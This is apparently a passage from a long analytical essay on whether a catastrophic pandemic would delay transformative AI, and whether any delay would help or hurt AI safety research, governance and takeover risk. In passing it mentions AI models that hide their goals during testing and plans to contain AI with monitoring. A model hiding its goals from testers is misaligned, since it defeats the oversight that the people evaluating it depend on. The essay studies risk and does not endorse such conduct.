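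Tomasik's original essay suggested that even pure negative utilitarians, who think that only reducing suffering matters, might want to prevent catastrophes, because a violent world would build crueller AI. In July 2015 he added a note saying that he had changed his mind about some catastrophes, though not about war. He now thought that some, malicious biotechnology in particular, were too likely to cause complete extinction for this argument to work. For a negative utilitarian, extinction would prevent the suffering that a civilisation spread across space might contain. He therefore stopped supporting work to reduce extinction risks other than those from AI.

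The change depends on extinction and on an ethical view that few people hold, so it does not affect his reasons for thinking survivors would handle AI worse. The essay also says that nobody should support a catastrophe, even if it turned out to improve cooperation, because so many people care deeply about preventing such disasters and there are better ways to improve the future.

### What the survivors would value

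Later writers have focused less on whether humanity would recover from a collapse and more on what sort of society would emerge. In his chapter on collapse and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), Haydn Belfield says a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or permanently prevent recovery, though he rules out neither. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse for humanity's further progress than today's.

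In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives two reasons to expect a worse society after a catastrophe that killed billions. First, the catastrophe might destroy existing democracies. He thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history ran again, so whatever replaced those democracies would probably be less free. Second, he expects the survivors' culture to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas. OscarD doubts that either claim deserves much confidence.

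The claim about trust bears directly on AI takeover. In the same essay, MacAskill considers how the United States and China might slow AI down at its most dangerous stage. Both would like a slower pace, but each fears that the other would secretly speed up. He thinks they might still manage it, because each could detect cheating through espionage and respond, and because the leading country could promise to share power and wealth with the other. Survivors who did not believe such promises, or could no longer check them, would find it much harder to reach an agreement.

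A pandemic might also remove a check on the country that leads in AI. MacAskill points out that essential parts of the chip supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which gives those countries bargaining power over the leader. If their industries failed and the leading country eventually rebuilt the whole supply chain at home, those countries would lose that power.

The damage could be large even if each effect were modest. MacAskill suggests treating the value of the future as the product of how well people do on several separate challenges, such as avoiding AI takeover, sharing power and deciding how to treat AI systems that may have moral rights. If there were five challenges and the present world scored 90 per cent on each, the future would be worth about 59 per cent of the best possible one. If a less trusting and less open-minded society scored 80 per cent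 on each, that value would fall to about 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, but such a society would plausibly do worse on most of the challenges at once.

Bad values normally have time to improve, but advanced AI might lock them in. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill says lock-in could result from developments such as a worldwide concentration of power or AI systems that enforce institutions indefinitely, though he is not very confident that these will occur. If they did, and AI arrived while people were still fearful and suspicious after a pandemic, those attitudes could become permanent instead of fading.

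This makes the length of the delay matter for a reason other than research time. Suppose a pandemic embitters politics for thirty years. If it delays AI by five years, the survivors build AI while politics is still bitter, but if it delays AI by sixty, they have time to recover first, provided that no new tyranny has entrenched itself. A moderate pandemic could therefore be more dangerous in this respect than one that did far more damage to industry, because it would upset governments without delaying AI for long.

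### Which worlds suffer catastrophes

A colleague of MacAskill's at Forethought has argued that a world government could prevent many global catastrophes that independent states could not, so catastrophes should strike open, decentralised worlds more often than tightly controlled ones. Anyone who prevents a catastrophe is therefore more likely than not to be preserving an open world. The colleague thought this might even be the main benefit of preventing catastrophes before advanced AI arrives. The argument does not depend on mass death making anyone's values worse.

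Suppose, for example, that the world of 2040 is equally likely to be open or under tight central control, and that the chance of a devastating pandemic is 10 per cent in the open world and 2 per cent in the controlled one. If a pandemic happens, the odds are five to one that it struck an open world. Suppose also that the survivors are equally likely to build either kind of society. Where a pandemic would otherwise have struck, preventing it then raises the chance that an open society builds advanced AI from 50 to 83 per cent, even though the pandemic in this example does not favour dictators.

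The argument needs the pandemic to be severe enough to replace the existing political order. A pandemic that killed a few per cent of humanity and left most governments in place would not do that. The argument also has little bearing on a pandemic that struck tomorrow, because people can already observe how open the world is and don't need to infer it from the disaster. Central control makes catastrophes less likely only if it covers the whole world, or at least ends the rivalry between great powers. Two dictatorships that each ran a biological weapons programme like the Soviet one might be more likely to cause a pandemic than a world of quarrelling democracies.

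## How long would AI be delayed?

Machines now do a growing share of the work of developing AI, and a disease would not directly harm them, so the delay that both sides of the argument take for granted is not certain. Its length is the time that development stops, plus the time survivors need to repair what broke, minus any time they can make up afterwards. The time made up is easy to overlook, but a recent decision at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how large it can be.

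### Six weeks that cost two or three days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

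Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that builds mathematical models of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he reported the group's median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later as a result. He thought this estimate was slightly too low.

The effect is so small because only pretraining stopped. Anthropic's researchers kept looking for better training methods and could use its chips for other work. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Either way, the researchers can apply what they learned in the meantime to the run that starts in January, so it should produce a better model than a run started in November and make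 up most of the lost time.

The same group found much larger effects from a rule that looks milder. If companies always had to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work would come about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The losses build up because a waiting period slows research, which makes the next models less useful for further research.

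A pandemic would be more like the waiting period than the postponed training run, because it would interrupt research at every company at once. If nobody did any AI research for six months, that would delay transformative AI by about six months, and possibly more if teams broke up.

### What a year of progress is worth

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the pace of AI progress for the evaluation group METR. They use a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If that pace continued, a one-year standstill would postpone a tenfold increase, to tasks of nearly seven working weeks.

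In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such figures greatly overstate what AI does in practice. He compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons doubled as fast as METR's, they would take about a year and a half to close this gap. Naam finds that they grow more slowly, so on his view transformative AI is further off than a lag of a year and a half would imply.

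The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Who is right about timelines affects the length of the delay as well as its starting point. If AI could replace AI researchers within about a year, most of the necessary chips already exist or are on order. Closing every chip factory would then cause little delay by itself, and survivors would need only working data centres and enough people to run them. If transformative AI instead needs another decade of ever larger data centres, the same closure would add years.

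### Researchers

Deaths among researchers would slow AI less than one might expect, as long as everything around them kept working. As an illustration, suppose that the speed of AI progress, as a share of today's, is

Nᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

Here N is the share of researchers who survive, C is the share of computing power still running, and a, a number between 0 and 1, is how much researchers matter relative to chips. If a is one-half, all the chips keep running, and a milestone is two years away, then losing 3 per cent of researchers delays the milestone by eleven days. Losing a third delays it by about five months, and losing 90 per cent by a little over four years.

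Nobody knows the true value of a. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that extra research labour, much of it from AI, has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without being held back by a shortage of computing power. This counts against the view that progress depends almost entirely on computing power, in which case a would be close to 0 and losing researchers would hardly delay AI. Davidson still thinks computing power may become the limit later.

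Surviving AI systems could do some of the dead researchers' work. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the gain. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI multiplies the speed of progress by about 1.7. But both estimates are for people working with AI, so they don't show how much AI could do without people. The size of the speed-up is also very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative.

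AI can't yet do some parts of AI research alone. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models do best where a computer can check the answer. Choosing what to work on next is harder to check, so a company that lost its experienced researchers could still write plenty of code but would be poor at deciding what to work on.

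AI systems could soon be able to replace human researchers. If the pandemic struck after that, the deaths would barely slow research, and the delay would depend almost entirely on the supply of electricity and hardware. The same disease could therefore delay AI by years if it came in 2027, but by much less if it came a few years later.

### Chip factories and their suppliers

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, which is a poor fit for chip-making because it depends on many skills that few people have. Suppose chip-making needs 100 specialisms and ten people in the world have each one. If a third of these people die at random, the chance that every specialism keeps at least one person is better than 99 per cent. If 90 per cent die, each specialism has about a one in three chance of losing everybody, and the chance that all 100 survive is practically zero. The real industry has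 more people in most specialisms, but it also needs more than one survivor in each. The ability to make chips would probably still drop sharply at some death toll between a third and 90 per cent.

The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, from suppliers in many countries, and ASML's engineers have to keep servicing it. Most of the chips made with these machines come from Taiwan, so a lot could depend on how one government responds. Taiwan closed its borders early in the COVID-19 pandemic and had recorded only about a dozen deaths by early May 2021. It might do the same in a worse pandemic and keep its engineers alive. But it imports nearly all its fuel by ship, and its chip factories would soon stop without those shipments.

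COVID-19 is the only recent test, and a mild one. The World Health Organization put excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at about 15 million, or 0.2 per cent of humanity. Worldwide chip sales still rose by about 7 per cent in 2020 and 26 per cent in 2021. The chip shortage had more to do with demand than with sick workers. Car makers cancelled orders early in 2020, people stuck at home bought computers, and by the time the car makers wanted chips again, chipmakers had committed their capacity to other customers. AI research did not visibly slow. OpenAI published GPT-3, the forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in May 2020, and that November DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier program.

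A pandemic that killed 3 per cent of humanity would kill fifteen times as many people as COVID-19 did. The victims might also be younger, since COVID-19 mostly killed old people, but the 1918 influenza killed unusually many people between 20 and 40. Chip factories would probably lose months of output, mainly because workers would be ill or afraid and ships would stay in port.

If a third of every region died, the leading chip factories might stop for years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, took about four and a half years to go from announcing its first Arizona factory, in May 2020, to volume production there around the end of 2024. It did this in a rich, peaceful country, with every supplier in business. Survivors might save time by restarting existing factories, but they would first need public order, power, chemicals and spare parts. If civilisation collapsed,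 nobody would make advanced chips until much of industrial civilisation had returned.

### Data centres, electricity, code and money

Data centres need few people on site, so a pandemic would be more likely to stop them by disrupting their electricity supply. Power stations need fuel deliveries, and networks need crews to repair lines after storms. In 2020 the operator of New York State's grid housed a few dozen control-room staff at work so that they would not catch COVID-19. Precautions like these would probably keep the power on in most countries if a pandemic killed a few per cent of the population. If a third died, power would be unreliable in many places, though survivors would use less of it and governments could reserve some for data centres. If 90 per cent died, most grids would fail within days or weeks. Some dams and solar panels would keep working and could power a village or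 a hospital, but probably not a large data centre.

Model weights and code are the inputs most likely to survive. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at ordinary precision, which fits on a single disk, and some companies publish weights that anyone can download. A milder pandemic would hardly threaten these files, so survivors would start again from today's systems or something close to them. But the files don't contain the unwritten knowledge of how to make the next model. After a long collapse, even the files would be at risk, since disks decay and reading old formats requires working computers.

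Funding could disappear faster than any of these. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres because they expect future customers, and investors might stop expecting them within a week. But the economic damage from a milder pandemic might not last. Robert Barro and colleagues estimated that the 1918 influenza reduced output in a typical country by about 6 per cent. Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor studied major European pandemics since the fourteenth century and found that real interest rates stayed low for decades afterwards. Each survivor had more capital, so borrowing was cheap. Low rates would make new data centres easier to finance, but they would also be less necessary because the existing ones would serve fewer people.

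### Could a pandemic hasten AI?

There is a serious argument that a pandemic could speed up AI development. AI systems do not catch diseases, and they already write most of the code at leading AI companies, which can run thousands of copies of a single system. With workers scarce and wages high, firms would have more reason to buy AI that replaced labour, and the income would pay for better models. Governments short of doctors and officials might relax the rules on using AI in their place. AI companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, and could switch these to research if demand collapsed.

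The history of farming gives the argument some support. At the end of 1964 the United States closed the Bracero programme, which at its height had brought in hundreds of thousands of Mexican farm workers a year. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found that the closure did not noticeably raise American farm workers' wages. Farmers switched to machines for crops such as tomatoes, where suitable machines existed, and grew less of the crops that had none. After the Black Death, many English landowners responded to high wages by turning ploughland into sheep pasture, which saved labour without requiring much invention.

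So scarce labour does more to speed up the use of machines that already work than the development of new ones. Like the tomato harvester, AI for software and office tasks already works, so firms would adopt it faster. But the worst shortages would be among nurses, drivers, farm workers and the technicians who keep power lines and chip factories running, and AI cannot yet do most of that work. If it could, the argument would be much stronger, because machines might keep the AI industry going even after a severe pandemic.

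A mild pandemic could still bring transformative AI forward by speeding up adoption. AI counts as transformative because of its effects, so if it spread quickly through an economy short of workers, it might qualify sooner without being any more capable. A new cold war of the kind Tomasik feared would also increase military funding for AI. The lowest plausible delay after a pandemic that killed a few per cent of people is therefore slightly below zero. At higher death tolls, broken supply chains would almost certainly outweigh the greater demand for AI.

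### Idle chips and an abrupt restart

A hardware overhang could shorten the delay and make it end more suddenly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that abundant cheap hardware is dangerous because more groups can afford to build advanced AI, which makes a race more likely and agreement on limits harder. Small groups may have no safety staff, and inspectors may not notice them. The essay discusses hardware that becomes cheap through progress, whereas after a pandemic it would become cheap because its owners had died or gone bankrupt.

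Training a leading model may need fewer chips than people had assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At the practical rate, 10,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. Companies own millions of chips at least this good, so survivors would need only a small fraction of them.

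backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw in Kaplan's figure bad news for treaties that would control AI by monitoring large data centres, because a small, unmonitored one might be enough. A reply noted that Kaplan was describing most of the year's models, so the very largest may have used more. The worry applies with more force after a pandemic, when governments might not even know who had the chips.

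Better methods would let the surviving chips do more. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for four hundredths of a cent. If that 13-fold pace continued, a world that lost nine-tenths of its computing power could get the same performance from the remaining tenth after about eleven months. It probably would not continue, because the researchers behind it would be dead, ill or busy. The figure also measures the cost of running a model to match an old score, and setting a new record costs more.

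The more people improve algorithms while the chips are idle, the more abrupt the restart would be. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Suppose that, for ten years after a pandemic, a few theorists make training 30 per cent more efficient each year while nobody can do a large training run. When the power returns, the first group to use the old chips would immediately get nearly 14 times as much out of them as before, and safety researchers would have had no chance to study the steps in between.

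Thirty per cent may be too optimistic if researchers have no computers to experiment on. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Davidson mentions that some new methods may help only in ever larger training runs. If so, progress would nearly stop when chip production did, and the jump at the end would be smaller. In any case, a pandemic should produce a smaller overhang than a law that banned large training runs but let factories keep making chips. The stock of chips would grow every year under such a law, but would shrink after a severe pandemic.

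The stock of working chips would shrink quite fast if the chips were in use. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days, equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips a year. If every such fault were permanent, a million working chips would become about 390,000 after ten years and 150,000 after twenty. The decline could be slower because many faults are repairable, or faster because failures become more common as electronics age. Nobody has run such chips for twenty years.

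Chips in dry storage should last longer. Many home computers from the 1980s still work. The power supplies, pumps and network equipment around the chips might fail first, and a flooded or looted building would be useless. A reasonable guess is that an overhang would remain dangerous for ten to twenty years, and perhaps thirty if someone maintained the equipment. The overhang therefore matters most if a pandemic badly damages the economy but leaves enough order for recovery within a generation. After a century-long collapse, the old chips would be useful mainly as examples to copy.

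### Estimates by severity

The ranges below are judgements rather than calculations from a model, and they apply only if governments do not ban advanced AI. For a pandemic that kills a third of every region, the low figures apply if existing chips are nearly sufficient for transformative AI and some research teams stay together. The high figures apply if survivors need new chips and must first spend a decade or more restoring order and trade. The range for a collapse has no upper limit because recovery is uncertain. The last column covers the case where AI systems could already do AI research without people when the pandemic struck, but could not yet maintain power stations and factories.

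| Severity | Main cause of delay | Judged delay if it struck now | Judged delay if AI research was already automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few per cent of humanity, governments intact | Illness, lost investment, interrupted shipping | From a few months early to two years late; most likely under a year | From a few months early to six months late |
| A third of one region with little of the AI or chip industry | Financial crisis, lost trade | Up to three years | Up to one year |
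| A third of every region, no general collapse | Chip-making, electricity, broken research teams | 2 to 25 years; most likely 5 to 10 | 1 to 15 years |
| 90% of humanity, but one industrial country keeps the disease out | Rebuilding the chip supply chain in one country | 5 to 50 years | 2 to 40 years |
| 90% or more, with collapse everywhere | Loss of industry, skills and power | 50 years to several centuries, or for ever | Much the same |

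## Would safety research gain from the extra time?

A five-year delay to transformative AI would help alignment researchers only if they could still do their work. People who want to slow AI down on purpose have plans for making the extra years productive, but those plans rely on several things that a pandemic would not provide.

### Chosen and involuntary pauses

The most detailed of these plans is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who worked on the plan, says that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The blogger Scott Alexander, another contributor, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Companies keep training AI in data centres that both countries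 inspect, and the two governments raise a limit on capabilities together. In the mid-2030s they hold the limit at the level of the best human experts and use vast numbers of these AI systems for alignment research.

Under Plan A, safety researchers keep their jobs and get more help. Companies have to publish how they train their models, so outsiders can check the work. After a pandemic, some researchers would be dead, and others would be ill, caring for relatives or working on vaccines. They might also have less to study, because a pandemic might close the data centres that run today's systems, whereas Plan A gives researchers stronger systems as the years pass. Even a deliberate halt can leave researchers with less to study. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, points out that a nearly complete pause would slow some of the more promising safety research.

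The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, so neither would have to take the other's word. A pandemic would hit countries unevenly, and a country that closed its borders in time might go on developing AI while its rivals could not. Even if every country had stopped, no government could be sure of that without inspectors, so each would have a reason to restart early. But a pandemic that closed the chip factories would have the advantage of slowing down developers who would never have signed a treaty.

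A deliberate slowdown also requires voters and politicians to take AI seriously, and after such a pandemic they would be thinking about hospitals and food. But emergencies can make governments do things that looked impossible a few months earlier. *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* gives the example of Covid-19, when governments confined people to their homes and handed out trillions of dollars. A government with emergency powers could restrict AI too, if officials had a proposal ready and a reason to consider it during the crisis.

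Researchers in a planned slowdown would know roughly how long they had. Alexander expects the useful period to be a decade or two, because arms agreements tend to collapse and better chips would eventually let small groups train dangerous AI in secret. After a pandemic that killed a third of every region, researchers might have two years or 25. The long chains of theory that Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind might not be finished in time, so a cautious researcher would choose short projects. Treaties are not very predictable either. One of the plan's authors, replying to a reader, put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50 per cent.

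### What the research runs on

Safety research is a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts 604 full-time workers in technical AI safety and about 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The figures come from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and guesswork. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, which would still be at most about 2,200 people.

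Good counts of the people working on capabilities (making AI more powerful) are hard to find. OpenAI alone was expanding to 8,000 employees in early 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an article on an anonymous website. That number includes salespeople and engineers who run data centres, so it overstates the company's research staff. The gap in spending is much larger. Assuming each of the 1,100 safety workers costs $300,000 a year, the field costs about $330 million. AI companies spend roughly a thousand times as much on data centres each year.

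The largest categories of technical work in the 2025 count are a broad group of mostly empirical projects, research on language models, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. All of this work needs models to examine, and some of it needs the newest ones, because a weak model may be incapable of behaviour that researchers fear, such as hiding its goals during a test. AI companies don't release the weights of most of the newest models. Experiments also need computing power. A few chips are enough to study a small model, but retraining a leading model to test an alignment method may take thousands.

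Many plans for solving alignment depend on AI assistants, which matter more each year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. He thought a few years might be enough for a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each as able as a human expert and thinking a hundred times as fast. If he is right, a pandemic that shut down data centres for ten years would remove the AI workforce most likely to make use of the time.

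Few people specialise in safety research, and they work in small groups. More than half of the technical organisations in the 2025 count have five people or fewer. If a disease killed a tenth of the population at random, a five-person team would have a 41 per cent chance of losing at least one member. A large company could replace that person from within, but a group of five might lose the only member who understood its main idea.

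### If a tenth of both workforces died

Suppose a pandemic kills a tenth of the people working in safety and a tenth of those working in capabilities. Safety falls from 1,100 people to 990, but the ratio between the two fields stays the same. Any later change in that ratio depends on who pays the survivors.

Suppose charitable donors and governments pay for 70 per cent of safety work and AI companies pay for the other 30 per cent. If a pandemic then leads donors and governments to halve their support because people need medicine and food, and the companies cut their safety teams in proportion to their own losses, the table shows what remains of each budget.

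| Fall in AI companies' money | Capabilities budget left | Safety budget left |
|---|---|---|
| One-quarter | 75% | 58% |
| One-half | 50% | 50% |
| Three-quarters | 25% | 43% |

The 70 per cent share is invented, but changing it would change only the size of the gap. Safety research loses more if donors and governments cut their support by a larger share than AI companies lose, and less if the companies lose the larger share.

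In a milder pandemic, safety research would probably lose more than AI development, because customers would still pay for AI while foundations and governments dealt with the emergency. In a financial collapse, investors might abandon AI, while a foundation with savings could keep paying a few hundred researchers for years. But many safety donors made their money from AI. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the safety community would probably be fairly rich if AI advanced quickly, because of its investments in leading companies. A crash in those companies' shares would leave less money for both safety research and AI development.

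Equal budget cuts could slow AI development more than safety research, because a company that can no longer buy new chips has trouble training a larger model, while a safety researcher can keep studying an old one. But safety teams inside companies share chips with other teams, and executives who feared for the company's survival might give those chips to the work that earned money.

### Bostrom on when to wait

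Even a well-funded field would gain more from some years than from others. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people should wait before launching superintelligence. He takes a person-affecting standpoint, counting only the interests of people who already exist. This standpoint is very different from his Maxipok principle, and he leaves humanity's long-term future for later work.

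He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. Aligned superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. On those figures, launching it at once would be better for people now alive than never launching it, unless the chance that it would kill everyone was above 97 per cent. Waiting may be better still, because safety research reduces the risk. But people die of other causes while they wait. Let p₀ be the risk if people launched superintelligence today, r the rate at which research reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

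t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, they should launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, among others:

| Fall in risk each year | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

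Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk, but the table shows how much depends on that rate. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and research normally cuts it by a tenth each year, to 45 per cent after one year and 17 per cent after ten. If a pandemic slowed research so much that the risk fell by only a hundredth each year, it would still be 45 per cent after ten years, and from Bostrom's standpoint the wait would not have been worth it. If the yearly death rate doubled and research continued normally, the best wait would fall from 9.4 years to 4.3, because more people would die during each year of waiting.

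Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research advances at a steady pace. Before anyone has built a system capable enough to matter, researchers must work with weaker ones and guess what will carry over. Once such a system exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their own research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year after that, and then diminishing returns. The best plan in many of his examples is therefore to reach high capability quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In some, it is worth speeding up development before the pause. The early burst of progress is an assumption of his model, so this result depends on whether he is right about how safety research works. The assumption is plausible, though, given how much of the field now depends on having models to test.

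A pandemic would come at an arbitrary moment. If it were equally likely to start in any of the next twenty years, and the most productive period for safety research lasted about one year, the chance of it starting in that period would be roughly one in twenty. Even then, it might close the data centre that held the system. If it started earlier, it would lengthen the stage in which Bostrom expects safety work to be slower. Survivors could still pause once they had the finished system, but only if they were patient and organised enough.

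He also lists ways in which a badly designed pause could do harm. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or a recession might make people see the world as a struggle over fixed resources. A pause might come so early that people thought it pointless and refused another when they needed one. It might also leave a hardware overhang. A pandemic could cause most of these problems, and it would not bring the inspections and safety rules that a well-designed pause would include.

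For the people alive when it began, a pandemic's deaths would usually outweigh any benefit to AI safety. On Bostrom's figures for length of life, if the risk from AI is again 50 per cent and a pandemic kills a third of humanity and delays superintelligence by ten years, that risk would have to fall below 5 per cent for those people to live longer on average than with an immediate launch. Someone who gives great weight to future generations could disagree, and Bostrom notes that his earlier work allowed even very long delays on that view, if they reduced existential risk.

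### How much risk extra time might remove

Estimates of what extra time is worth nearly always concern deliberate slowdowns. Kokotajlo thinks humans will more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continues. He would put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent if Plan A, which involves about ten years of delay, went ahead. He does not attribute this large improvement to the delay alone. Under Plan A, rivals also stop racing, companies publish their methods, guards and monitoring systems contain the AI, and AI researchers do most of the alignment work, none of which a pandemic would provide.

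Another researcher, who puts the chance of AI takeover at about 30 per cent, has guessed that a two-year pause could cut it by a third or a half. The pause would have to come when AI could do all the work relevant to safety but was not yet far beyond human ability. In a race, developers might have only a few months at that stage and devote perhaps 7 per cent of their effort to alignment. A pause would give them about ten times as long, and they could raise the share to 70 per cent, so they could do about a hundred times as much alignment work. If a pandemic caused a two-year delay at the same stage, but killed or diverted half the staff and left the share at 7 per cent, developers would do only about five times as much alignment work as in a race. If the pandemic came before AI reached that stage, much of the work might not apply to later systems.

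A sceptic in the same exchange put the risk from AI at 4 per cent and doubted that a one-year pause would reduce it much. The sceptic thought that safety research depends on seeing how people use AI in the real world, so stopping the technology would also stop researchers from learning. If that is right, a pandemic that interrupted the use of AI would be worse for safety than a pause that stopped only the training of stronger models.

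Forethought judges that the risk of AI takeover is probably lower if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027, though it gives no figures. With the later dates, more people and money would go into safety, scientists would know more, and AI would probably advance less abruptly once it could improve itself. A pandemic would undermine the first two advantages by shrinking the safety field and slowing the rest of science.

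The third reason also fails, though less obviously. Forethought expects a later transition to be slower partly because a late date would mean that AI is hard to improve. If progress is difficult throughout, it will take longer both to reach the critical stage and to get through it. A pandemic would postpone the date without making AI harder to improve. The survivors could therefore wait twenty years and still face the same abrupt advance, or a faster one if they had idle chips.

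Forethought also mentions a way that delay could make things worse. Today's models learn first from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values, and models built later by a different method might not have this advantage. A long chip shortage would make such a change of method more likely, because it would encourage researchers to look for methods that need less computing power. Some of the safety research on today's models might then be useless.

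The same essay estimates how good the future would be if no AI takeover occurred. The estimate is 30 to 50 per cent higher for 2035 than for 2027, but lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because the authors expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. Although they say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, their estimates don't support the idea that every added year helps.

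### What could continue

Safety research could plausibly hold up better than all this suggests. One commenter on *AI 2040* argued that computing power is "basically useless" for the theoretical alignment work they trusted most, and would remain so for decades. They would have liked the world to have fewer chips. A contributor to the scenario proposed heavily restricting the supply of computing power while letting research on algorithms continue more slowly. They thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A pandemic that closed the chip factories but spared the universities would have some of the same effects.

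But few people do this theoretical work now. The 2025 count lists only about a dozen full-time workers at active organisations in its two most theoretical categories, though it must miss some. People who now run experiments could switch to theory if they lost their computers, but they would need time to learn it, and the field has few experienced theorists to teach them.

Researchers could also go on studying existing models. Anyone who had downloaded a model's weights could examine it on a modest number of chips, and many unsolved problems in interpretability do not require a newer system. In ten years of careful work on the models of 2026, researchers might learn a good deal about how such systems form goals, but they would not learn whether a much more capable system would deceive its testers.

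Building institutions needs even less equipment. Lawyers and officials could draft treaties and design inspections while no company was close to a breakthrough. Because no government would be giving up an immediate lead, governments might find it easier to accept limits, but they might also not bother to negotiate them.

Covid-19 provides a little evidence that the field can grow during a pandemic. Of the 70 technical organisations in the 2025 count, 12 were founded in 2020 or 2021, including Anthropic and Redwood Research. But that shows only that researchers can keep working during a disaster much smaller than a mass-mortality pandemic.

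In a pandemic that killed a few per cent of people, most safety research would probably continue, but the delay would be short. If research normally cut the risk by a tenth of its remaining level each year, one extra year would bring a 50 per cent risk down to 45 per cent. If a third of the people in every region died, the delay might be five to ten years, but research would be much weaker throughout. If it then cut the remaining risk by only 2 to 5 per cent a year, five years at the lower rate would also leave the risk at about 45 per cent, while ten years at the higher rate would leave it at about 30 per cent. These figures assume that the surviving governments and companies would be as willing to act on the research as they are today.

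## Does mass death make societies more authoritarian and less trusting?

Safety research reduces the risk from AI only if governments and companies act on it, but Beckstead and MacAskill both expected the survivors of a great catastrophe to have worse governments and less trust. Past pandemics are an imperfect test of this expectation. The 1918 influenza and COVID-19 are well documented but killed at most a few per cent of people. The Black Death killed a far larger share, but in farming societies ruled by kings and lords.

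### Workers and lords after the Black Death

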